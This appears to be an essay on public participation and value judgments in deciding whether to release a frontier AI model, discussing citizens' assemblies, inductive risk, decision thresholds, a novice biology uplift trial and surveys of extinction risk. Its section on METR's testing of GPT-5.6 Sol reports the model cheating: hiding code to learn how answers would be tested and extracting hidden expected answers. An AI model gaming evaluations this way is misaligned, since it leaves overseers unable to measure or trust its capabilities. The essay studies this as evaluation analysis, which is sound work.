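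The choice of questions can change the decision even if the risk estimate stays the same. Suppose specialists agree that the probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and the citizens would accept anything below 1 in 10,000. If the citizens were asked only about the chance of catastrophe, they would support release. If they were also asked who can stop the model, they might learn that only the developer can cut off access, and that nobody could if the developer published the model for anyone to download. They might then support release only if the regulator could suspend access within a day.

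The broader remit can sometimes lead to a less strict recommendation. If specialists put the probability at 1 in 5,000, citizens with the same limit would oppose release. But citizens who asked about benefits might learn that a few hundred laboratories would do nearly all the useful research. They could then recommend access for only those laboratories, which might bring the probability below their limit.

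The broader question isn't neutral either. "For whose benefit" encourages suspicion of the developer, much as "acceptable" encourages compromise, and small changes in wording are known to change survey answers. Answering the broader question also doesn't establish how likely an attack is. A regulator that asked only about ownership and control could approve a model from a well-governed public laboratory that was more dangerous than any built by a private company. The citizens need both questions, and the case for adding the one about control is strongest if people say they care about control when given the chance.

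### What participants raised

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran an early test with OpenAI, which had agreed to consider and respond to what the public said. According to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the 1,000 participants matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. They repeatedly chose between two statements to show what they most wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public", and they could add statements of their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

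The organisers wanted risks they could turn into evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves, but much of what participants ranked highest did not fit. The top three of 15 categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society deals with risks. Every specific type of risk ranked lower. Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. This suggests that people asked about safety want to talk about who is in charge.

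The ranking only partly supports Jasanoff's list. Statements about the structure of the AI industry, including monopolies, came seventh, and statements about who has access and who is affected came fourteenth. The organisers grouped the statements themselves, so a different grouping might have produced a different order.

They also had to decide which statements to allow. They removed one that said humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on it. A legislature could have, but they were an organisation designing evaluations with a developer. Nobody knows how it would have ranked. A statement that AI should be "regulated like nuclear weapons" stayed in and finished third from last, which suggests that a ban might have done badly too, although participants may have disliked the comparison more than the strictness. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that researchers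 needed to evaluate people's overreliance on AI more thoroughly. It did not mention regulation, although a call for regulation had ranked second.

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 came closer to an open agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* introduces it by asking what role "we" want AI to play, and the organisers did not give the 40 members a list of issues. On the second of four days, the members identified issues and voted on them, which left eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five. Groups could propose merging two issues if they explained why. One issue was dropped as a separate topic but could still be raised under the others.

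The first of the five was how far the state should be involved in AI and responsible for it. According to the EPFL AI Center, members also wanted to limit AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, and proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of their 20 proposals set a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, even though 63% of the 734 people surveyed before the assembly were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

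The members also didn't ask anyone to stop building AI. They called for lasting public funding for AI research and development and named EPFL, where the professor who gave the opening presentation worked, as a possible recipient. This doesn't show that anyone steered them, and in an exit survey 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. But asking about AI's role assumes that it will have one, and an assembly held at a trade union's offices might have heard a different introduction.

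Researchers in Brussels controlled the question more tightly. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury on a hypothetical AI system that would ration electricity between households during a shortage. The researchers selected 20 residents, of whom 14 attended the first session and nine the last. Because the project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used for this purpose. One juror complained afterwards of "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jury produced seven guiding principles, such as fairness and privacy, and the researchers concede that these closely resembled the abstract lists that experts write without citizens.

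In *Ana Pop Stefanija*, an interview about the jury, Rogliano and Pop Stefanija discuss how hard the jurors found it to decide who should get electricity. Pop Stefanija then raises the excluded question of whether technology should decide such things. The jurors might have had a useful answer after 24 hours of deliberation.

Two larger panels held in Brussels had official sponsors. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", the kind of online environments some companies call the metaverse. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 citizens for their views on the further development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed both panels. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the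 questions were framed as if development would continue, with any challenge to it out of scope. They call the result "citizenwashing", the use of public participation to create an illusion of public backing. Only one of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

The Belgian citizens were able to discuss power, so the criticism goes slightly too far if it implies otherwise. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which Belgium's EU Council presidency published in 2024, the panel wrote that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, have the power to decide AI's direction. It asked how to balance profit with the common good and warned that such monopolies could endanger democracy. The organisers' influence is easier to see in how the panel responded to these concerns. The organisers had stressed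 that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and the panel's remedies included making sure that Europe earned enough from AI. They had also asked for broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations, so the panel's worry about monopolies never became a demand that an official would have to accept or refuse.

These exercises differ too much in method to isolate the effect of asking an open question, and most relied on volunteers. Still, participants kept raising control and responsibility, even when the organisers had asked about something narrower. They rarely asked for AI to stop, though some had little opportunity to. This gives the regulator good reason to let citizens discuss who can withdraw the model, but it is weak evidence that they would refuse it.

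### Three objections

A regulator might complain that Jasanoff offers no rule for weighing the answers. Suppose the citizens conclude that patients in rich countries would gain most, that people in poor countries would suffer most in an epidemic, and that the developer could withdraw the model within hours. The four focal points don't turn these conclusions into a yes or a no, whereas the simple rule from decision theory does give an answer.

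Jasanoff's defenders can reply that the rule accounts only for what someone has put into it. If nobody counted the loss of public control as a loss, the result would be the same whether or not the public kept control. This is a fair point about what to include, but two citizens could give identical answers to all four questions and still vote differently. The regulator needs something besides the four questions to weigh the considerations they raise.

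Another worry is that the assembly will take on so many questions that it decides none of them. Forty hours is a short time to settle who should own AI. The Swiss members covered five issues in four days, and one of their proposals was to adopt protective measures and adapt training in anticipation of changes at work, which is hard to oppose but also hard to carry out. Petit and Oleart accept that organisers have to narrow a topic somewhat to keep it manageable. If the 100 citizens spent every session on the future of the industry, the regulator would still have to rule on the developer's application, but without their advice. A cap on the number of issues, like the Swiss cut from eight to five, reduces this risk. Separating what the regulator can decide from what only a parliament can decide also helps.

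The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to frame the discussion about framing. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, chose AI as the theme of the 2024 panel. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but the organisers had already chosen the subject and the speakers. Pop Stefanija and Heyman propose that the people most affected define the problem themselves. That might work for electricity rationing in one city. But frontier AI affects almost everyone, and whoever picked the most affected group would be making another framing decision.

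The regulator can start with a draft list of questions that others can change, and explain its reasons publicly. It does not need a neutral starting point, and none exists. Jasanoff observes that few governments have a systematic method for revising how they first framed an issue, and this process would be a modest start.

### Letting citizens amend the remit

The simplest method is to fix one stage at which members may change the remit. In the regulator's case it could work as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

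1. Before the assembly meets, the regulator publishes a draft remit. It lists the options and harms it has left out, with a reason for each.
2. During the first weekend, members hear from the developer, its critics and some of the medical researchers who want the model. They then have half a day to propose changes. Specialists may answer questions but have no vote.
3. Members vote on the proposals. A change needs 60 of the 100 votes, and the assembly may add at most two questions and one option.
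4. Within a week, the regulator accepts or refuses each change in writing. It may refuse only if it has no legal power over the matter or if nobody could gather the evidence in time.
5. The remit then stays fixed, and the specialists finish the factual brief to fit it. The regulator sends refused questions to whichever public body could act on them and publishes the reply.

If members review the draft remit before they have learned anything about the model, they are unlikely to notice what the draft omits. In the virtual worlds panel, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse in the final working session. But if members change the remit after the specialists have finished the brief, they will have no evidence on the questions they added.

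The Swiss assembly is the nearest precedent, although its members built an agenda from scratch rather than amending an official remit. People who start from a draft may stay close to it. The regulator could also refuse every awkward proposal as outside its powers, and publishing the refusals would embarrass the regulator but not prevent them. The vote may also exclude questions about vulnerability, because a danger that falls on a small group may never attract 60 votes. The regulator could therefore let any ten members attach a question that the specialists must answer in writing, even if the whole assembly never debates it.

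Suppose the draft asks only what chance of an attack is acceptable. The citizens add a question about who can withdraw the model and an option to restrict it to accredited laboratories, and the regulator accepts both. A majority of the citizens also proposes considering a national halt to frontier AI development. The regulator has no power to impose one, so it refers that question to parliament. Because of the citizens' additions, the specialists must now find out how quickly the developer could cut off access, whether anyone could keep using a copy afterwards, and how much of the medical research would go ahead under the restricted option.

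## Value judgments in measuring what AI systems can do

Even after the regulator has told its specialists what to measure, they still face inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. They may miss a real danger if they require a lot of evidence before reporting it, but if they require little, they may raise a false alarm and delay research that would have saved lives.

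### Whether scientists should accept hypotheses

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Others had pointed out that scientists rely on values when they choose what to study. Rudner thought this point too weak, because an opponent can reply that the choice comes before the science begins. The same reply would apply to the regulator's choice of remit. Rudner wanted to show that scientists make value judgments in scientific reasoning itself.

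Rudner argued that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. We would want a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about the problem in those terms.

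Scientists can leave more of the value judgments to others by reporting how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accepting or rejecting it. Rudner anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must still judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough. But his argument doesn't show that the two judgments matter equally. A tester who reports 5% when the evidence supports 6% has made a mistake, but usually a much less harmful one than a tester who declares a dangerous model safe.

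Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and only assign probabilities to them. In his example, a physician wants to inoculate a child, and a vet a pet monkey, from a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the physician and the vet can each decide whether to use it.

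A single verdict of "safe" cannot be right for everyone who would use it, because they have different decisions to make about the AI model. The regulator has to decide whether to allow its release to the public, a hospital whether its own researchers can use it under supervision, and the developer how heavily to guard its files against theft.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physicists list Maxwell's equations as laws in textbooks without saying how well confirmed they are. He replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious he faced. The regulator has a more practical problem, because its testers need a probability to report and can only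 reach one by making many smaller decisions.

### Three readings of the same slides

Douglas examines these smaller decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, then mounted samples of liver tissue on slides and counted the animals with tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results when they set limits for dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the same slides at least twice, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.

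The three readings differ a good deal. Douglas reports that 20 of the 50 female rats given the middle dose had liver tumours according to the 1978 reading, 27 according to the 1980 reading and 9 according to the 1990 reading. Among the 86 rats given no dioxin, the counts were 9, 16 and 2. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification meant to make the categories clearer, but they still disagreed and settled each case by majority vote.

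A pathologist who sees a borderline growth in a dioxin study has to decide whether to call it malignant. Calling every borderline growth malignant will rarely miss a cancer, but it will make dioxin look more harmful than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation. Calling them all benign will make dioxin look safer than it is, at the expense of public health. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

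In all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin. The pathologists' choices therefore affected how potent dioxin looked, but not whether it was linked to liver tumours in these rats. To set a limit, a regulator needs to know how potent it is.

Blinding the pathologists to which rats received dioxin would be a limited safeguard, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers and a trained eye could pick out those slides. Most of the borderline growths were also on those slides, so a habit of calling borderline growths benign would lower the count for the dosed rats more than for the others.

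In Douglas's account, values bear only on how much evidence to demand. They can't stand in for evidence, since wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. They matter only where a mistake is reasonably likely and would have foreseeable consequences outside the laboratory, so a physicist who studies the coherence of atom beams can ignore them.

Her argument challenges Jeffrey more strongly than Rudner's did. A pathologist decides how to count borderline growths before anyone calculates the probability that a dose causes cancer, and the people who use that probability may never learn of the decision. The dioxin slides suggest a partial remedy, which is to report all three counts so that readers can work out how much the result depends on how the slides were read.

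### When to treat a model as dangerous

How much evidence to demand can be worked out from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the regulator treats a harmless model as dangerous, and M the cost of a missed danger, in which it treats a dangerous model as harmless. Assume that a correct decision costs nothing. Jeffrey's standard for a rational choice is to pick the option with the best expected result, which here means the lowest expected cost:

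- If the regulator treats the model as dangerous, it pays F only if the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it treats the model as harmless, it pays M only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M.

The regulator should treat the model as dangerous when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore

p > F ÷ (F + M).

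The cut-off depends only on how bad one outcome would be relative to the other, so nobody has to measure how bad either is on its own. Jeffrey gives the example of a skater at a frozen lake who believes the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and who would dislike a soaking exactly as much as they would enjoy skating. Getting soaked and missing the skating are equally bad, so the cut-off is a 50% chance of a soaking. The chance is only 20%, so the skater should go ahead.

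Suppose the testers agree that the regulator's model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 99F), the cut-off is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, and the regulator should treat the model as dangerous. If a missed danger is 9 times as bad (M = 9F), the cut-off is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, and it should not. Two testers who agree on every measurement and on the 5% could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

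The formula can also show what ratio a tester's conclusion implies. A tester who calls the model harmless at 5% is acting as if a missed danger were no more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because a ratio of 19 puts the cut-off at 5%. The tester may never have thought about the ratio, and the citizens may have a very different one in mind. The citizens are entitled to ask what ratio the conclusion assumes.

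The rule can't be used if nobody can justify a number for p. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision rule whose worst expected result is least bad, which doesn't require probabilities for the hypotheses. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he granted that it might be wise in some circumstances. If the regulator has to make a single decision with no more tests to come, Wald's approach requires treating every model as dangerous whenever M is larger than F, however reassuring the evidence about p.

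### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met a problem much like that of the borderline growths when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

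GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed how METR would test the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. The time horizon depends on how one scores those attempts:

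| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model can do without cheating, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. The 270-hour figure probably overstates it, because finding a hidden answer takes a different skill from doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

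The best scoring method also depends on what the reader of the results wants to know. A company that plans to use the model as a programmer should count a cheated task as a failure, because it would receive worthless code. A security officer might worry most about the cheating, since a model that gets around the rules of a test may get around other restrictions. But for that purpose, a count of successful exploits would be more useful than a time horizon that mixes exploits with honest work.

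To see how the seriousness of each kind of error affects the decision, suppose the regulator requires extra security for any model that can do more than a 40-hour working week of software tasks unaided. Suppose it also reads METR's intervals as rough probabilities, though confidence intervals are not strictly probabilities. Under the standard method, about 2.5% of the probability lies above 40 hours. With M = 99F, the cut-off is 1%, so the regulator should require the extra security whichever scoring method it uses, even the one that gives the lowest of the three figures.

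With M = 9F, the cut-off is 10%, and the result depends on the scoring method: the model passes under the standard method and fails under the other two. But the regulator doesn't need much doubt about the standard method to change its decision. If it thinks there is a one-in-six chance that discarding the attempts is the better guide, the overall probability rises just above 10%, because more than half of the probability under that method lies above 40 hours.

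METR used other evidence to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Other test results that OpenAI had shared with it, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks. It was reasonable to use evidence from outside the three figures, and this evidence would lower the regulator's estimate of p. But the trend is weaker evidence in the case that matters most, a real jump in capability, because relying on the trend would make that jump look like a measurement error too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says that it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

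### A laboratory trial with novices

One question on the regulator's list was how much more often novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model than with a search engine. It looked safely factual if there was time for a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with the large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) available in mid-2025. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and LLMs with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

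The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant, and could easily be reported as showing that AI gave novices no help.

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. The researchers had limited the chance of a false alarm to 5%. A miss was therefore nearly 13 times as likely as a false alarm, although anyone worried about biological attacks would think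 the miss much worse.

If testers make it harder for a result to count as significant, they get fewer false positives but more false negatives, and making it easier has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, they need a more accurate or larger study. Douglas puts the cost of one two-year cancer study with 200 rats at about $3 million, and a study that keeps 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks isn't easy to repeat on a larger scale either.

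Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to LLMs multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs might lower the success rate or more than double it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which gives it less weight than the primary endpoint, but their other statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. People with LLMs also completed more at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

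Unlike METR's figures, this estimate comes with probabilities that can be used directly in the formula. Before using them, someone has to decide how much help would make a model dangerous. In the table below, the 85.5% and the 2.5% follow from the trial's published results. The other two are approximations that assume the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Increase in success that counts as dangerous | Probability that the true increase is larger | If M = 9F (cut-off 10%) | If M = 99F (cut-off 1%) |
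|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase at all | 85.5% | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Double | About 13% | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 2.62 times | About 2.5% | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| Triple | About 0.9% | Not dangerous | Not dangerous, narrowly |

The same trial can therefore support treating the models as dangerous or as harmless. Someone who counts any help as dangerous should consider the models dangerous at either ratio, even though the primary endpoint showed no benefit, while someone who worries only about a tripling can be fairly relaxed. Hong and colleagues make this kind of judgment about size when they summarise their results by saying that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures and brought a "modest" benefit, though they also give the numbers a reader needs to disagree.

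The table applies only to the models in the trial. Newer models may help more, and novices may get better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. These are reasons to change p, regardless of how bad someone thinks an error would be.

### Conventions and value judgments

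Some of the choices behind these results are conventions, meaning that their main merit is that everyone makes them the same way, so people can compare results. METR's use of a 50% success rate is an example. It could have used 80%, which would be more informative for a company that needs reliable software, while an attacker who can try many times might be content with 10%. But if METR changed the rate for each model, nobody could tell whether models were improving.

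Other choices are value judgments because justifying them requires deciding which mistake is worse. The clearest example is the ratio of M to F, followed by how much help to a novice counts as dangerous. Evidence about how attackers work can inform the second choice, but people who agree on that evidence may still disagree about how much extra danger is acceptable.

The same choice can be a convention in one setting and a value judgment in another. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that said the usual levels of significance, such as 5%, were not sacred and had become established in practice without rigid theoretical justification. In a journal, the 5% level does little harm, because later researchers can repeat the study. When a regulator releases a model because a trial found "no significant difference", it accepts the weighting of a missed danger against a false alarm that the convention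 implies.

One task in the biology trial, growing cells in culture, shows how much can depend on conventions. Among everyone assigned to a group, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour 5.9% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Among only the people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the probability was 2.5%, which is significant. Researchers usually prefer to count everyone, because the people who drop out may differ between the groups, and Hong and colleagues had chosen that as their main analysis in advance. That is a good reason unrelated to the consequences of error, but a regulator should not act very differently on 5.9% than on 4.9%.

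Hong and colleagues also changed the success criterion for one of the core tasks, producing a harmless virus. After the trial, they cut the required yield to a fifth of the original because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of material. They did this before they knew which participants had used LLMs, so they could not have been trying to favour either group. The dioxin pathologists lacked this protection. The new criterion could still affect how many people succeeded overall, and so how difficult the procedure appeared to be.

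METR's treatment of cheating is harder to classify. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible convention for a standard method of comparing models. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have done the tasks where it cheated honestly is a question of fact, which METR might partly answer by fixing the bugs and rerunning the tasks. If the regulator has to act before then, its choice among the three figures should depend partly on which way it would rather be wrong, which is a value judgment.

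### Reporting every reading

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the ideal that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. He thinks advisers can avoid the value judgments Rudner and Douglas describe by stating their uncertainty and hedging their claims. An adviser who knows too little to give a probability can offer a range, or say only that something is possible, so Betz's proposal avoids one of the difficulties Jeffrey faced. If the claim is cautious enough, it is so unlikely to be wrong that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

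METR came close to following this advice. It published the result of each scoring method, explained why none was robust, and let readers choose among them. If it had published only the 11.3-hour result, a regulator with M = 9F would have cleared the model without knowing that the decision depended on how METR scored cheating.

But a claim can be too cautious to be useful. Someone who reported that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is between 5 and 11,400 hours would probably be right, but the regulator couldn't use the answer. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong. The adviser has to balance usefulness against the risk of error, and the consequences of an error are relevant to that decision.

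Testers can't report choices they don't know they have made. METR could score an attempt in three ways only after it had noticed the cheating. If it had searched less thoroughly, some exploits would have counted as honest successes in all three calculations. A table of results doesn't show the decision to stop looking for exploits, or the decision to stop testing after two weeks, because both are made before the results are tabulated.

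Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that advisers must communicate in a form policymakers can use, and that deciding what to say publicly is different from deciding what to believe privately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Betz cites in support of his view, uses a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. An adviser using those terms would have to call it "likely" that LLMs help novices, given the 85.5% from the biology trial. Readers could not tell whether the figure was 85.5% or 67%, and an adviser who feared missing a danger might prefer to round up to "very likely".

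Betz's approach works well in the biology trial because the factual brief has room for the table of four possible increases. Citizens who had never studied statistics could find the row that matched their concern. Steele's objection still applies to the choices behind the estimate of 1.4, but a note on those choices would be enough, since the other statistical models gave similar results.

The objection is stronger against the time horizon. Citizens can read three figures, but a rule requiring extra security above 40 hours needs a single figure, so somebody must choose a scoring method. If the regulator waits for the results before choosing, the developer will argue for the method that gives the lowest figure. The regulator should therefore choose the method before testing begins, taking into account the citizens' view of the two errors, and still publish the other figures.

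In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) proposes a way for advisers to simplify without imposing their own values. They can state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different social goals. In the regulator's case, the specialists could write that the results support release if a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and delay if it is 99 times as bad. Citizens could then discuss the ratio. The specialists would still decide which ratios to show, so they should include the ratio at which the recommendation changes.

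### Paying attention to unlikely disasters

As M grows, the cut-off falls. When a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, the formula is close to F ÷ M, so doubling M roughly halves the probability at which the regulator should act. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues more generally that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. OpenAI has applied similar reasoning when placing a model in a higher danger category as a precaution.

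Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that seals might fail in cold weather, and they argued for a delay the evening before the launch. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them. NASA management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For an AI system that threatened all of humanity, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

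Price criticized a 2023 editorial in Nature that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe need a much stronger case than people who want others to take it seriously. Medicine and law also set unequal burdens of proof. An emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

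The principle is most convincing as advice about what to investigate. Suppose a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the regulator would let a model through at a 5% probability of danger. Suppose a further test would reliably catch the danger, and running it is only a hundredth as bad as wrongly holding the model back. The test is then worth running at any probability above about 1 in 900, so the regulator should run it. F, the harm from a false alarm, is much larger for a ban than for a test. If the model would speed up a cure for a common disease, wrongly banning it could also lead to many deaths, and Price's principle would apply to that loss as well.

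A familiar objection to reasoning of this kind is Pascal's mugging, named after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises a huge reward in exchange for a wallet. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can make the reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. In the same way, anyone could stop the release of any model by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster, because the formula has no minimum probability below which the regulator can ignore a risk.

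Price considers the objection reasonable but replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. Price also argues that the objection doesn't currently apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster, including some for human extinction, are far from tiny.

The second reply depends on the first, because a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a large reward. The regulator needs some reason to believe the number. A regulator that acted on the biology trial's 2.5% chance that LLMs multiply novices' success by more than 2.62 would not be giving in to a mugger, because that chance is small but not tiny and is based on what 153 people did in a laboratory. Nobody can run a similar trial of an AI catastrophe, so in that case Price's reply is only as reliable as the judgment of the experts who supply the probabilities.

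## Value judgments in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

In September 2026 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies how AI may develop, published a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The regulator's specialists might well put this figure in the factual brief, since some of the 100 citizens are bound to ask how likely the worst outcome is. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues the year before. The organisation received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

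AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the previous round of the survey. To get a single number, AI Impacts had to choose an outcome, a period, an assumption about policy, the people to ask, the wording of the question and a way to combine the answers. Some of these choices are value judgments, some are conventions, and evidence could in principle settle the rest.

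### Several kinds of 10%

By the autumn of 2026, several other estimates of about 10% were circulating. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes another from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions an MIT AI Risk Initiative report on the views of more than 270 experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models.

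| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Policy assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated |
| Hubinger ("greater than 10%") | Extinction | Next ten years | None stated |
| Hinton | Death of all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards |
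| Language models (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated |

Experts are further from agreeing on a measurement than the headlines might suggest. The event in the MIT estimate could happen without killing anyone, because $100 billion of damage is enough to qualify, and a single severe hurricane can do that much. The researchers' answers run from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% of the language models' answers fall between 3.5% and 15.8%, but this agreement adds little evidence, because developers train their models on much the same text.

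### Which outcome counts

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often treat as one. Extinction means that every human has died. Irreversible collapse means that any survivors can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its future, though people might remain alive and prosperous. Each outcome needs its own evidence. Anyone arguing that AI could kill everyone has to explain why scattered populations would not survive or adapt. Disempowerment needs no such explanation, because it could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions.

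AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment and left respondents to decide how much power humanity would have to lose for the outcome to count as "similarly" severe. Each respondent therefore made a value judgment before giving a probability, and the published figure doesn't show those judgments.

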